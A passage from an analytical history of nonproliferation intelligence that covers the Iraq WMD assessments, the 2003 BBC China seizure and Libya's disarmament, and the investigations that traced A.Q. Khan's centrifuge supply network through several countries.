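The 1995 conclusion was also more modest. UNSCOM inferred past production from the missing growth media and did not estimate how many weapons Iraq still had, whereas in 2002 the agencies made claims about current stocks and programmes, mostly from old information. UNSCOM could also visit Al Hakam and put its evidence to Iraqi officials, while the United States had no embassy or other official presence in Iraq.

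### Iraq's deception as a defence

Defenders of the intelligence agencies argued that nobody could reasonably have concluded that Iraq had no banned weapons. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons, deceived inspectors for years and obstructed their work. The agencies had also underestimated Iraq before. In November 1990 they thought it was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, but learned after the Gulf War that its programme was far more advanced than they had realised. Other countries' intelligence services also believed in 2002 that Iraq had banned weapons. According to the Iraq Survey Group, only a handful of Saddam's closest advisers knew of some of his decisions to halt nuclear work and destroy chemical and biological stocks.

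Iraq was also still disguising its purchases. One of its front companies prepared two sets of papers for banned imports, one listing the real goods and the other listing harmless ones. It described spare parts for tanks as air-conditioning systems. An analyst who trusted Iraqi paperwork would have been wrong about many military purchases.

The US commission accepted much of this defence. It thought that the agencies had started from a reasonable hypothesis, and it did not blame them for missing what so few Iraqis knew. But it objected that they came to presume the hypothesis was true, and that almost no evidence could persuade them otherwise. Some analysts treated evidence against the hypothesis as a sign that Iraq was hiding its weapons well. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, for example, they called this a cover story.

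The reply is convincing, particularly for the tubes. The false story about racing cars showed that Iraq had something to hide, but sanctions gave it a reason to lie whether it was making rockets or centrifuges. The effect of such a lie on the odds of the centrifuge explanation depends on how much more likely the lie would be if that explanation were true:

*new odds = old odds × (chance of the lie if for centrifuges ÷ chance of the lie if for rockets)*

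If an Iraqi buyer would have lied nine times out of ten about either of two banned purposes, the likelihood ratio is 1 and a lie does not change the odds between them. Iraq's record of deception was a good reason to distrust its statements, but analysts could not use it to determine which purpose the buyer had in mind.

The commission also criticised the agencies for not telling policymakers how little evidence they had. It found no sign that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements. The Institute for Science and International Security partly blamed the Bush administration for exaggerating the nuclear threat and the case that the tubes were meant for a nuclear programme. It also faulted how the agencies reached agreement, which let weak evidence prevail over strong evidence. The commission's finding on pressure is compatible with the institute's charge of exaggeration, since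 analysts can get an estimate wrong without pressure and officials can then overstate it.

Suspicion of Iraq was at least a good reason to send inspectors back. Within 100 days of their return, the IAEA had exposed the forged papers and found the most likely explanation for the tubes. It had also begun to examine Iraq's foreign purchases as a whole. It sent teams with customs investigators and computer specialists to trading companies and the purchasing departments of state factories, where they copied about 4,000 pages and 100 gigabytes of data. The IAEA was still analysing this material when inspections stopped on 17 March 2003, days before the invasion.

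## The BBC China seizure and Libya's disclosure

Days after inspections in Iraq stopped in March 2003, a British intelligence officer flew to Washington with a message from Libya that Muammar Gaddafi's government wanted to "clear the air" about its weapons programmes. *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey, 2017) describes the nine months of secret talks that followed. In October, during the talks, officials stopped the BBC China, a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. In December Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles.

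### From buyer to seller

The centrifuge parts came from A.Q. Khan's network. In the early 1970s Khan worked in the Netherlands for Urenco, a European consortium that enriches uranium for power stations. Corera's *The nuclear shopping-mall* recounts that he stole Urenco's centrifuge designs after India defeated Pakistan in 1971. Khan took the designs home and built a purchasing network, mainly of European businessmen, to supply Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), Dutch prosecutors later chose not to renew charges against him, partly because they could not obtain the documents he had taken to Pakistan.

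Pakistan then moved to a faster type of centrifuge, which left Khan with surplus parts for the older one. In the mid-1980s he began to export through many of the channels he had used for imports, and he bought extra parts for the newer type to sell abroad. A supplier would have had trouble telling whether an order from one of his companies was for Pakistan or for a foreign customer.

Iran was the Khan network's first big customer. In 1987 its officials met in a Dubai hotel room and paid about $3 million for a set of designs. They struggled to buy the parts on their own, so in 1993 they returned to buy machines and components. North Korea received about two dozen centrifuges and some measuring equipment around 2000, according to RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* (2023).

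Libya had asked Khan for help in 1984, but he refused because Libya could not have used the technology. From 1997 Libya bought 20 complete centrifuges of the older type and most of the parts for 200 more. In September 2000 it received two of the newer type and then ordered another 10,000. RUSI estimates that this order required about a million parts, or roughly 100 for each machine. Pakistan's surplus could not have covered that, so the network had to get new parts made. The CIA believed that Khan had charged Libya $100 million, but the Libyans told its officers, when asked about that figure, that they had thought the price was $200 million.

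### The offer to Iraq

Khan may also have tried to sell to Iraq. In 1995, among the papers at Hussein Kamel's farm, inspectors found an Iraqi intelligence memo to the nuclear weapons programme about an offer from Khan. It was dated 6 October 1990, during Iraq's occupation of Kuwait. The translation in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Correspondence between the MIC and the Petro Chemical Group* (1990) lists designs for a bomb, and equipment from Western Europe supplied through a company Khan owned in Dubai. *Documents Indicate A.Q. Khan Offered Nuclear Weapons Designs to Iraq in 1990* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2004) reports that a related paper put the price at $5 million in advance plus a 10 per cent commission on purchases. The offer came through a middleman who claimed to work for a company owned by Khan's brother. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Project AB*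 names him as Malik Zahid.

The Iraqi scientists suspected a trap. Jafar Dhia Jafar, who led the programme, wrote that they had ignored such proposals before because hostile parties used them for entrapment. On 15 October the programme asked the intelligence service to get a sample of the designs and calculations. The programme's former leaders later told inspectors that no sample came, and the Gulf War began three months after the offer.

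The IAEA first tried to investigate without revealing what it had, because Iraq tended to admit only what it thought inspectors already knew. In 1996 the agency asked Iraq about all significant offers of nuclear help. According to the agency's account, relayed in *Letter dated 3 December 1997 from the Secretary-General* (Annan, 1997), an Iraqi official said he kept a file of such offers and would hand it over. On later visits, the person responsible for the file was on holiday, on sick leave or otherwise unavailable. In July 1997 Iraq said the file no longer existed.

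That autumn the agency gave an Iraqi minister, Humam Ghaffour, one letter as an example of its evidence. A handwritten note on the archive's copy of the October 1990 memo records its delivery to "Dr. Hammam" in Vienna on 30 September 1997, so the memo was very probably that letter. Ghaffour promised to look into it, but the matter was still open when inspectors left Iraq in December 1998. Pakistan's government and Khan denied making any offer.

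The inspectors could not confirm the offer because they had only an Iraqi account of what a middleman had said. Iraq had apparently bought nothing, so there was no invoice, bank transfer or bill of lading to look for abroad. The memo was evidence that Iraqi officials had received a proposal in Khan's name, but not that Khan had sent it.

Later evidence makes the offer more believable. Libya admitted in 2003 that it had acquired nuclear weapon design material from Khan. The Day's *Saddam weighed nuclear 'package' deal* (2010) describes further documents, including a 1990 letter attributed to one of Khan's business associates, that suggest the offer was broader than the memo indicated.

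### From Malaysia to Taranto

For the Libyan order, Khan relied on B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman based in Dubai. Tahir placed much of the work with Scomi Precision Engineering, a Malaysian company whose workshop and files later became important evidence. Gertz (2004) reports that a Singapore company supplied 300 tonnes of aluminium tubes in a grade not subject to export controls. According to OODA Loop's *Malaysian Company Tied to Nuclear Trade Network*, the Malaysian company's owner said it had shipped the finished parts to a Dubai company in four consignments between December 2002 and August 2003.

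RUSI describes how traders could hold and repackage goods in lightly regulated free trade zones. The network could have hidden the parts' origin by relabelling the boxes in Dubai, but it did not do this thoroughly. Malaysiakini's *Secretive Swiss consultant kept Scope in the dark* reports that the boxes investigators later opened still carried the Malaysian company's name.

The fourth consignment left Dubai on the BBC China, a German-owned ship. US officials said American and British intelligence had learned of the cargo in late September, according to HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya's hand*. The United States then approached the German government and the ship's owner, BBC Chartering and Logistic of Hamburg. DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya* (2004) cites officials who called the company extremely cooperative. The ship had passed through the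 Suez Canal and was less than two days from Libya when it changed course for Taranto in southern Italy, escorted by a US Navy vessel.

The ship reached Taranto on 3 or 4 October, depending on the account. US and Italian officials gave the captain the numbers of the containers they wanted unloaded. American military trucks took five 40-foot containers holding thousands of centrifuge parts to a guarded warehouse. The BBC China then continued to Libya.

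On 31 December 2003 US officials said that the cargo had not been on the ship's manifest. Tobey, who had served on the National Security Council staff and interviewed several of the officials involved, writes that the manifest listed it as "used machine parts". His version is more specific and probably right. The officials who spoke in 2003 may have meant only that the manifest did not mention centrifuges. The difference matters because a customs officer could find an unlisted container by comparing the manifest with the containers on board, but a container with a plausible description would pass that check.

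### Intelligence and commercial papers

Most of what officials knew before the ship docked came from spying. In February 2002 US intelligence recorded Khan and Matuq Matuq, the head of Libya's nuclear programme, discussing centrifuges. The CIA also had an informant, Urs Tinner, a Swiss member of the network who had helped set up the Malaysian factory. Arms Control Wonk (2006) summarises a book by the journalist Ron Suskind in which Tinner tells the agency about the shipment. Gertz instead credits an intercepted message about Khan and Tahir, which he says arrived in early October. If officials already knew about the cargo in September, the message could not have been the first warning, but it could have confirmed what Tinner said.

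Commercial information helped officials act on the tip. Only the ship's owner could quietly order the captain to change course, and officials did not have to search the whole ship because they had the container numbers. Public accounts do not say whether those numbers came from an informant, the owner or the shipping papers. Without the tip, the commercial papers would not have revealed what the cargo was, because they described used machinery going from a trading centre to a country that bought a lot of machinery.

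After the seizure, investigators traced the manufacturer from the name on the boxes. According to the Malaysian police report (Malaysia Police 2004, reproduced by Iran Watch), CIA and MI6 representatives met the head of Malaysia's Special Branch on 10 November and named Tahir and the Malaysian company. The two agencies had probably known both names before October, but now they had boxes that the Malaysian police could compare with a local factory's output. The police then investigated with the IAEA's cooperation.

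The seizure also gave the two governments evidence they could show Libya. When their negotiators met Gaddafi in early September, he angrily denied having banned weapons. They could not have contradicted him then without revealing a recording or risking an informant's exposure. On 7 October a British officer could tell the Libyans about five containers of centrifuge parts without explaining how anyone had known which ship to stop. Oxoid's sales file had helped UNSCOM in much the same way, because inspectors could cite it without mentioning Israel.

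This only partly protected the sources. *They Will Laugh at Us*, a scholarly study of Libya's decision, recounts that the CIA warned Tinner and other informants beforehand that Khan would probably suspect a mole. Six weeks later the negotiators used the recording after all, giving a copy on CD to Libya's intelligence chief, Musa Kusa. This was less risky by then because the seizure had already alerted the network.

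British and American officials had argued for some time about when to act against Khan. Waiting would let them learn about more of his customers and suppliers, but the customers would keep receiving equipment. Parts for the newer centrifuges had been reaching Libya since December 2002. The shipment at Taranto was the fourth from the Malaysian factory, and the first three had presumably reached Libya.

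The Americans also prepared for Khan's reaction. On 25 September, about a week before the seizure, the CIA director George Tenet showed Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, blueprints that Khan had sold. Tenet presented the sales as a betrayal of Pakistan because Khan was a national hero, and few Pakistanis would have turned against him for breaking other countries' export rules. Khan confessed on television in early 2004. Pakistan put him under house arrest but never let the CIA question him directly.

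### The dispute over the Proliferation Security Initiative

President George W. Bush had launched the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) in May 2003. Its members, 11 countries at first, promised to help each other stop shipments of banned weapons and related materials. When news of the seizure came out, the US State Department presented it as proof that the initiative worked. Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, and John Bolton, the State Department official in charge of arms control, repeated the claim throughout 2004.

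John Wolf, who was assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation at the time, contradicted them. He told Boese, in *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented*, that the operation was "separate" from the PSI and had grown out of earlier work on Khan's network. A foreign official agreed. Rice then described the initiative more cautiously, as a "framework for action", but Robert Joseph, one of the PSI's architects, later implied again that the seizure was a PSI success, according to the Arms Control Association's *Interdiction Initiative Successes Assessed*.

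Even CIA officials disagreed about the PSI's role in the seizure. Tenet wrote that it had "almost nothing to do with" the PSI. Stephen Kappes, the CIA officer who led the talks with Libya, said the PSI was the reason they could bring the ship into harbour. The two men may have had different parts of the operation in mind. The PSI did not find the cargo, but Germany and Italy had joined it and promised to help in this kind of situation. Tobey thinks the ship would almost certainly have been stopped without the PSI, but that the PSI almost certainly made this easier.

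That seems a fair judgement, although the evidence that the PSI made much difference is thin. Officials had the ship in port within about a week of learning about the cargo, but the owner's willingness to help could explain that speed just as well, and Germany had stopped such shipments before the PSI existed. The initiative gave its members no new legal powers, so a refusal by the owner would have been a harder test. For such cases, the United States negotiated separate agreements that speed up permission to board ships, and by June 2005 it had signed them with Liberia, Panama, the Marshall Islands and Croatia.

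### Why Libya gave up its programme

Bolton also claimed that the seizure had played a "major, perhaps dispositive role" in Libya's decision to disarm. According to The National Interest's *Polishing Up the Story on the PSI*, he told Congress that Libya had refused to discuss verification seriously until the seizure. The order of events in 2003 supports part of his account.

| Date in 2003 | American and British action | Libya's response |
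|---|---|---|
| March | Agree to test Libya's offer to talk | Had asked to "clear the air" |
| April to August | Hold three meetings and insist on verification | Suggests it would end its programmes, but does not accept verification |
| Early September | Ask Gaddafi for inspections | Denies having banned weapons; says that "visits" might be possible |
| 3–7 October | Seize the cargo and tell Libya | Agrees to a visit by technical experts |
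| 19–29 October | First visit | Gives information on missiles and chemical weapons; says its nuclear work is for power |
| 20 November | Hand over the recording of Khan and Matuq | Agrees to a second visit |
| 1–12 December | Second visit | Admits to a nuclear weapons programme and reveals weapon designs |
| 19 December | Welcome Libya's statement | Publicly renounces the programmes |

Libya started the talks more than six months before the seizure, so the seizure cannot explain why it wanted a deal. Sanctions are a better explanation. The UN had imposed them in 1992 over the 1988 bombing of an American airliner above Lockerbie, Scotland, which killed 270 people. In 1998 the United States and Britain offered to have the UN sanctions lifted if Libya surrendered two suspects for trial. Libya did so in April 1999, and the UN suspended its sanctions. Separate American sanctions remained, and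 US officials told Libya that these depended on its weapons programmes. By 2003 Libya was producing about half as much oil as at its peak in the 1970s, and a quarter of its workforce was unemployed.

Settling the Lockerbie case also made a weapons deal more attractive. Until the late 1990s the United States had wanted Gaddafi out of power, so he had little to gain by disarming. *They Will Laugh at Us* argues that after that, his main worry was whether the Americans would attack him anyway once he had confessed. On this account, which fits the table well, Libya admitted only what it learned the other side already knew, because such admissions revealed nothing new.

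But sanctions had not persuaded Libya to stop buying. It ordered the 10,000 centrifuges after the UN had suspended its sanctions, and the parts kept arriving during the talks. When the British officer confronted the Libyans about the BBC China, they said that people who knew nothing of the talks had arranged the shipment before the talks began. That may be true of the original order, but a government that had already decided to disarm could have cancelled the delivery or mentioned it.

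Some IAEA officials instead believed that Gaddafi had told the Americans about the shipment himself to show good faith, according to the Mail & Guardian's *UK, US agents let nuclear parts slip past to Libya* (2004). Their account is hard to reconcile with the excuse the Libyans gave in October, or with their insistence later that month that they wanted only nuclear power. The agency had also been kept out of the talks, so its officials were poorly placed to know.

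Bush and his vice-president, Dick Cheney, gave much of the credit to the invasion of Iraq. Gaddafi was certainly afraid of being next, but his government had made contact before the invasion, and he hesitated when US troops captured Saddam Hussein in mid-December. The British prime minister, Tony Blair, had to telephone him to promise a positive response if he disarmed openly.

The seizure most plausibly affected how soon Libya let experts in and how much it told them. Libya had not agreed to a date for a visit before October, and the first team arrived 12 days after the British officer told it about the seizure. The two governments' discretion may also have mattered. Bolton had planned a press conference, but Tenet stopped it, and Gaddafi's son Saif later said that this had convinced his father that the two governments were not looking for a pretext to attack. Even so, Libya did not admit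 that it wanted nuclear weapons until it had also heard the recording. Without either piece of evidence, it might have offered to give up its chemical weapons and missiles and tried to keep the centrifuges.

### What the IAEA learned, and what everyone missed

Libya had been under IAEA safeguards since 1980, but the agency learned about the weapons programme only after the two governments had finished negotiating. They had not told the agency about the October and December visits. On 29 December Libya gave the agency a four-page summary of more than 20 years of undeclared work, and inspectors then had to establish whether the summary was correct and complete.

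Inspectors could check the summary best where a legitimate company had made the sale. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004) records that Libya imported 1,587 tonnes of uranium in ore concentrate between 1978 and 1981, in 6,367 containers. Documents from the two producers confirmed the total. Libya had reported 1,000 tonnes at the time and did not have to report the other 587 because they arrived before its safeguards agreement took effect. Information from a European company also showed the agency that Libya had first tried to buy a uranium conversion plant in 1981 or earlier.

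Purchases through middlemen were much harder to check. About 16 kilograms of uranium compounds that Libya had bought in 2002 had no bills or shipping documents, and the labels on most of the bottles named a different substance. Libya said that it had ordered 20 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges enrich, from Khan's network but had received only three cylinders. These held about 1.65 tonnes in total, or 8 per cent of the order. The agency could measure what was in the cylinders, but it had no seller's ledger to show whether Libya had received any others.

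Libyan officials said that they had never received some of the centrifuge parts they ordered, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA*. A US official saw three possible explanations for the missing parts: the suppliers had cheated Libya, the parts had gone back to the sender, or somebody else had them. The last was the most worrying because it could have meant that the suppliers had another customer.

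In March 2004, one more container of parts for the newer centrifuges arrived in Libya. The IAEA, which learned of it from Libya, reported that the authorities who seized the BBC China had missed it. Accounts differ about where the container came from. The Mail & Guardian traced it to Malaysia, while an expert quoted by the Business Recorder said that the parts had been assembled in Turkey and sent through Dubai.

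Arms Control Today reports that the container had been on the BBC China in October. If so, the five-month delay in its arrival is odd, since the ship had been less than two days from Libya. Someone may have unloaded the container elsewhere and sent it on later. If it came from Turkey, that would help explain why officials missed it, because an informant who knew the Malaysian factory might not have known about goods from Turkey. The list of five container numbers was accurate but may not have covered everything the network had put on the ship.

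Libya's disclosure was also incomplete. After rebels overthrew Gaddafi in 2011, the new government found several hundred munitions filled with mustard agent that he had never declared. The American and British teams had missed them in 2003 and 2004, even though Libya had shown them almost everything they asked to see.

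## Tracing the Khan network through its suppliers

In January 2004 Libya let the United States remove its centrifuge parts and related equipment. IAEA experts then examined them in America to check Libya's disclosure and help trace Khan's suppliers. That August the IAEA reported that it could confirm some of Libya's account only with help from foreign sources, and that court cases were slowing its enquiries. By 2008 it had traced the manufacture and shipping of the equipment to 13 countries, including Malaysia, South Africa, Turkey and Liechtenstein.

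### Matching parts to papers

A White House photograph shows President George W. Bush in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, holding the aluminium housing of a centrifuge motor that Libya had handed over. The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010) includes a delivery note from November 2001 for the metal that went into such housings. Bikar Metal Asia, the Singapore subsidiary of a German company, sold the metal to a Malaysian company, which had it sent to Kirag, a workshop in Switzerland. Kirag made the housings, and other members of the network fitted the motors in Turkey.

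A customs officer in any one of these countries would have seen only part of the route. Malaysia, the buyer's country, might have had no customs record, because the metal went straight to Switzerland. The seller's delivery note connected three of the countries and listed Urs Tinner as the contact.

The best-known evidence was the cargo of the BBC China, but the Americans refused to let IAEA inspectors examine it, according to the Mail & Guardian's *‘I was framed’* (2004). The inspectors found similar equipment in Libya, some of it with stickers from Khan's laboratory in Pakistan. They also interviewed members of the network and questioned supplier states.

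In its final report on Libya, the IAEA used two levels of confidence. It called a Libyan statement "consistent" if the statement agreed with everything the agency knew, and "not inconsistent" if nothing credible contradicted it but there was too little evidence to confirm it.

| Libya's statement about | Evidence the agency used | Finding in 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Its order for the newer centrifuges | Equipment, samples, interviews, payment and shipping papers | Consistent |
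| A uranium conversion plant bought in the 1980s | Equipment, manufacturers, their government, a middleman's former employee | Consistent |
| An agreement with Khan in 1991 | Interviews, shipping papers, manufacturers' messages | Not inconsistent |
| Receiving no more uranium hexafluoride than it declared | Interviews with Libyans and network members | Not inconsistent |
| Designs for other nuclear plants, on microfiche | The designs, some of the engineers, export licensing information | Not inconsistent |

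Inspectors could examine what Libya had received in both purchases with the higher rating. The uranium hexafluoride was harder to verify. Interviews supported Libya's statement that it had received only three cylinders. The agency established the cylinders' route but could not confirm where the material came from, even after comparing its impurities with samples in historical databases.

The agency identified some of the engineering companies involved with the microfiches and interviewed engineers who had worked on the designs in 1986. Their employer had told them that the work was secret and that the plants had to suit a hot, dry climate, but they never learned who the client was. Another government reported that nobody had obtained a licence to export such technology to Libya. The numbers on Libya's two storage boxes were not consecutive, so other boxes may have been missing, but Libya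 said it had received only those two.

### Scomi and Bikar Metal

The Malaysian buyer in the Bikar papers became Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE, in December 2001 and had about 30 permanent staff. Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) reported that Tahir, Khan's middleman in Dubai, gave it a one-off order for parts worth 13 million ringgit (about $3.5 million). SCOPE's staff believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry in Dubai.

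Tahir also sent Tinner to the factory as a technical consultant. Tinner took back his drawings whenever the staff finished a component, saying he was protecting trade secrets, and erased the copies on the factory's computer. When he left in October 2003, he took the computer's hard disk and his own personnel file. SCOPE still had its delivery notes and packing lists. They showed that it had sent 14 types of component to Aryash Trading Company in Dubai, but police found no document showing that SCOPE had exported anything to Libya.

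SCOPE publicly named a different customer, Gulf Technical Industries of Dubai, according to Energy News Bulletin's *Scomi sullied Libyan nuclear scandal*. Paul Griffin, who ran that company, told reporters that he had bought nothing from Malaysia. Police found a delivery note from August 2002 addressed to Gulf Technical Industries, but it does not disprove Griffin's denial, because Tinner had the goods sent to another Dubai company, Desert Electrical Equipment Factory.

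The police list of parts from the BBC China adds up to 25,442 pieces of nine types. Three of the types, including the outer casings, number 2,208 each. If a centrifuge needs one of each, the cargo held enough of these parts for 2,208 machines, or 22 per cent of Libya's order for 10,000.

Bikar's papers could help investigators estimate how many more casings SCOPE had made. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, SCOPE cut each tube of a certain size into two casings:

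*2,208 casings ÷ 2 = 1,104 tubes*

With a complete set of invoices, an investigator could count all the tubes of that size, double the number and compare it with the casings found in Italy and Libya. The doubled number would be the maximum number of casings, since some metal was unusable. In March 2002 Bikar asked one of its own suppliers for a discount because about 20 per cent of the tubes delivered were of poor quality.

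The institute also argues from that complaint that Tinner apparently still wanted the parts to work in early 2002. The complaint followed a fax that SCOPE had sent to Bikar at Tinner's request, with 15 drawings showing defects in the tubes. However, Tinner later said he had falsified some centrifuge components, and some accounts date his work for the CIA to 2000 or 2001.

SCOPE maintained that it had made ordinary industrial parts. According to the Taipei Times (2004), its spokeswoman said its engineers lacked the expertise to know what such parts were for, and that the company would have no reason to refuse a similar order. American and European officials replied that the parts were highly sophisticated and had few uses other than enrichment. Malaysia's nuclear licensing board sided with the company. The board's experts could not identify the parts' purpose from photographs without seeing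 more of the machine.

The police cleared SCOPE, which later closed. The company was awkward to investigate because the prime minister's son had a stake in its parent company (Taipei Times, 2008). Even so, the published evidence does not show that SCOPE's managers knew about Libya. Tinner's secrecy might have worried a more careful company, but many legitimate customers also guard their drawings.

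The police account is less reliable on the raw material. The police said that SCOPE had bought only uncontrolled grades of aluminium from Bikar, so its staff had no reason for suspicion. But a Bikar invoice from June 2002, addressed to Tinner at SCOPE, also lists high-strength tube for the rotors of the older centrifuge. This tube is on international dual-use control lists, and exporters usually need a licence for it. Another Malaysian company near SCOPE made the rotors, which may explain why the police did not mention the tube.

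### The plant in South Africa

Libya also needed pipes, pumps and controls to connect its centrifuges. The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* traces the order for these parts to a dinner in Dubai in 1999. Tahir asked Gerhard Wisser, who ran a South African engineering firm, whether he could make pipework for what Tahir called a refinery. Wisser later told police, "I couldn't quite believe it, but left it at that." He passed the job to Johan Meyer for a commission of about $1 million. Meyer's company, Tradefin, had a factory outside Johannesburg. Wisser and Meyer had both worked on South Africa's own nuclear programme in the 1980s.

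A lathe that could make centrifuge rotors led investigators to Tradefin. The network had shipped it there from Dubai in late 2000, but Tradefin could not obtain the right steel and returned it in December 2001. American investigators later found the lathe in Libya, along with a trail of import and export records. In December 2003 the United States asked South Africa to look into Tradefin.

South African police at first found evidence only that the lathe had entered and left the country. The much larger system that Meyer had built was still in his factory, so there was no export record of it. On 1 September 2004 police raided the factory and found the system packed in 11 shipping containers. It weighed 200 tons and was worth about $33 million. Five trunks held designs, manuals and photographs. Two days before the raid, the IAEA had reported that it was investigating a consignment of process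 equipment meant for Libya that had never arrived. This was very probably Meyer's Tradefin system.

The police were lucky that the evidence had survived. After the BBC China seizure, Wisser destroyed papers at his own firm and sent Meyer a text message: "The bird must be destroyed, feathers and all". Meyer did not destroy the system, which his lawyer said he regarded as a work of art.

The find also corrected Tahir's testimony. He had told Malaysian police that Gotthard Lerch, a German engineer, had tried and failed to obtain pipes from South Africa for Libya's workshop, although Libya had paid. If investigators had accepted this, they might have stopped looking in South Africa.

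The Los Angeles Times reported that the system would have served 1,000 centrifuges, but the South African charge sheet gives 5,832, according to the Mail & Guardian's *SA’s nuclear bazaar* (2006). The larger figure is more plausible because Libya had ordered 5,000 of the newer centrifuges and then doubled the order.

The network planned to export the system through Mozambique using a fake contract for water treatment plants in Jordan. Jordan was one of six governments that gave South African prosecutors evidence or other help, according to the National Prosecuting Authority (2007). Wisser also admitted to supplying Pakistan in 1995 and to forging order forms that year to get vacuum equipment from Leybold Heraeus, Lerch's former employer.

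### The Turkish workshops

Workshops in Turkey assembled centrifuge motors and the electronics that controlled their speed. They imported components from Europe and elsewhere, then shipped the finished goods to Dubai under false end-user certificates, according to an Institute for Science and International Security study summarised by Dawn.

The Wisconsin Project's *Turkey Transshipment Chronology* names two companies, ETI Elektroteknik and EKA, that reportedly bought 40,084 ring magnets from Germany. About half went to Dubai and the rest to Pakistan. German export papers would have shown only that the magnets went to Turkey. A Turkish customs inquiry in 2005 reportedly found that companies had sent Libya components worth millions of dollars.

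Tahir told Malaysian police that the BBC China had also carried Turkish goods, which the authorities let through to Libya. He said he sent another Turkish consignment, of electrical equipment, two weeks after the seizure. His account supports the suggestion that the container missed at Taranto held goods from Turkey, although he had a reason to draw attention away from Malaysia.

### Comparing Libya's purchases with Iran's

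Libya's first account of its dealings with the network went back only to 1995. In early 2007, network members told the IAEA about earlier contacts, and Libya then added two episodes. It said Khan had offered to sell it centrifuge technology in 1984, but it had declined because it lacked the necessary people. In other accounts, Khan was the one who refused. Libya also disclosed the 1991 agreement, under which it received drawings and some components. The 1992 UN embargo kept it from carrying out the rest, and much of what it had ordered stayed in storage in Dubai.

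Libya had few papers from this period, which it blamed on repeated reorganisations, so the IAEA compared its account with shipping documents, manufacturers' messages and the statements of Iranian scientists, who had seen the equipment in Dubai and received some of it. The scientists' statements supported Libya's account. Inspectors could also ask Iran what equipment it had received and when, then compare its answers with the papers for Libya's order.

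IAEA experts also compared several electronic versions of the drawings that Libya handed over, to work out their dates and source. The designs shared features with centrifuge parts that inspectors had already seen in Iran, which pointed to a common supplier without relying on either government's statements.

Tahir said that in 1994 or 1995 Khan had him send two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan through Dubai to Iran on an Iranian company's ship. The buyer, he said, paid about $3 million in cash, delivered in two briefcases. Inspectors could ask Iran about the date, quantity and price, but they had few outside records to consult because no bank had handled the payment and the shipping company was Iranian.

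Used machines also carry traces of earlier use. Inspectors had found particles of enriched uranium on equipment in Libya, and Libya said the particles came from its foreign supplier. In May 2005 Pakistan gave the IAEA some centrifuge components to sample, and the results supported Libya's account. Iran had also bought retired Pakistani machines, so inspectors could use the same samples to judge whether traces on Iran's equipment were there when Iran bought it or came from undeclared enrichment.

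Designs were much harder to trace than machines. The IAEA found that members of the network had substantial information on making nuclear weapons, including documents more up to date than a related one found in Iran. Much of the network's sensitive information was electronic. A member could copy a file for another customer without buying or shipping anything, so investigators could not draw up a material balance for the designs.

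### Khan's silence and the Tinner files

Pakistan gave the IAEA components and information but never let it interview Khan. Investigators had to reconstruct his dealings from his associates' statements and files, and many of those associates were facing prosecution.

Swiss investigators had seized the files of three of them: Urs Tinner, his brother Marco and their father Friedrich. According to *A Case Study of Illicit Transfer*, the family's help to Libya had been "all but invisible" to the authorities until Libya gave up its programme. Bonner and Smith reported in *Pakistani Said to Have Given Libya Uranium* (2004) that Marco said Urs had not known who would use the parts made in Malaysia, or for what.

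On 14 November 2007 the Swiss government ordered everything in the files destroyed, including nuclear weapon designs, arguing that the designs could fall into the wrong hands. In *Affaire Tinner* (2009), the parliamentary inquiry by the Délégation des Commissions de gestion judged the order disproportionate. The justice ministry had known about the designs for 16 months without any serious security alert. The United States had suggested handing them to a nuclear-armed state on terms that would have kept them available to Swiss prosecutors, but the Swiss government never considered this. It also destroyed the ordinary papers because nobody had separated them from the designs in time.

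The papers were destroyed in February 2008, before the examining magistrate had seen any of them. When he asked the federal police to help him find copies, the head of the police office refused. According to Physics Today's *Swiss nuclear proliferation smuggling case had CIA link* (2008), former US officials told the New York Times that the United States had urged the destruction mainly to hide the Tinners' relationship with the CIA. With the papers gone, nobody could check Khan's claim that they would have gone "a long way" towards proving his innocence.

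Some copies survived in Switzerland. In 2009 the government gave prosecutors access to them, after consulting the IAEA and replacing the sensitive passages on weapons with filler text. It could presumably have protected the originals in the same way. The IAEA also agreed that Switzerland could store the papers safely, according to Swissinfo's *Planned shredding of nuclear papers “illegal”*. When the case ended, Swiss authorities gave the agency a few documents on enrichment and destroyed the copies under its supervision, according to TagesWoche's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files*.

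The courts convicted few people and gave most of them light sentences. The Tinners accepted a plea bargain in 2012, and prosecutors asked for sentences shorter than the time the Tinners had already spent in custody (Morocco World News, *Swiss engineers in Libyan nuclear case to avoid more jail*, 2012).

In South Africa, Wisser pleaded guilty in 2007 and received prison terms totalling 18 years, all suspended. His employee Daniel Geiges, who was gravely ill, received a suspended sentence of 13 years. Prosecutors dropped the charges against Meyer in return for his evidence. Lerch's first trial in Germany stopped in 2006 over the admissibility of evidence, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Progress in Wisser nuke trial* (2007). A German court convicted him in 2008. Malaysia detained Tahir but had not tried him by 2006.

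Lenient deals helped investigators somewhat. Wisser and Geiges both had to cooperate with the authorities, and the South African case produced an affidavit from Tahir, which appears in the Institute for Science and International Security's *South African Documents*.

### The IAEA's trade analysts

Before 2003 the IAEA had noticed weak signs of undeclared work in Libya but could not tell whether they mattered. In November 2004 it created a Nuclear Trade and Technology Analysis Unit to bring together what it knew about procurement networks and look for new ones. *Unfair Trade* (Tarvainen, 2009), written by the unit's head, explains that a secret nuclear programme leaves traces because it has to buy sensitive goods on the open market.

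In 2006 the agency began asking governments and companies to share such traces voluntarily. It was particularly interested in export licences that governments had refused and enquiries that companies had not filled. UNSCOM had used similar evidence in 1995, when European companies described Iraqi orders they had turned down.

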